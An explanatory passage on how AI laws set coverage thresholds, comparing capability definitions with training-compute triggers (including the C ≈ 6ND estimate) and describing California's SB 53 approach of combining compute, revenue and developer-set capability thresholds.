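| Text | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 agreement | AGI | A panel of experts |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Better than humans across most domains, or able to disempower humanity | A new federal department |
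| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | The federal government |
| Executive Order 14434 | None beyond being AI | No decision needed |

Lawmakers who don't want to rely on this kind of judgement often use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. For example, Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would cover developers who start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The bill also mentions superintelligence, but a developer could know that the law applied without deciding whether its model was superintelligent.

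For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the number of operations used in the main training run.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model that each piece of text passes through.
- D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, that the model trains on.

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would apply. The developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but can usually measure the model's abilities only after training has begun. An inspector with access to the company's records could also check the number without being an expert on intelligence.

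Compute is a useful trigger because more of it has generally produced more capable AI. But Shah and colleagues also list data and better algorithms among the causes of progress, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, far below the threshold. A law with a fixed compute threshold would then fail to cover models as capable as the ones it was written for. It could also cover a large model with no dangerous capabilities.

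Training compute also doesn't account for capability that models can gain after training, for example by spending longer on each problem. Shah and colleagues mention that dangerous abilities could also come from several components working together, even if none is dangerous alone, and each component could be under the limit.

Lawmakers can deal with some of these problems by using compute to decide which developers to examine and then testing what their models can do. A California Assembly committee took this approach in July 2025 when it amended SB 53, an AI safety bill (California Assembly, 2025). The bill already had a compute threshold, and the committee added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to spare small companies. The bill also required covered developers to set capability thresholds, disclose when their models exceeded them, and document their response.

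Under this arrangement, the state doesn't need to define human-level AI or superintelligence. But developers choose the capability thresholds, so a company could set them too high or omit a dangerous ability. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring that outside evaluators test every developer's models for the same abilities.
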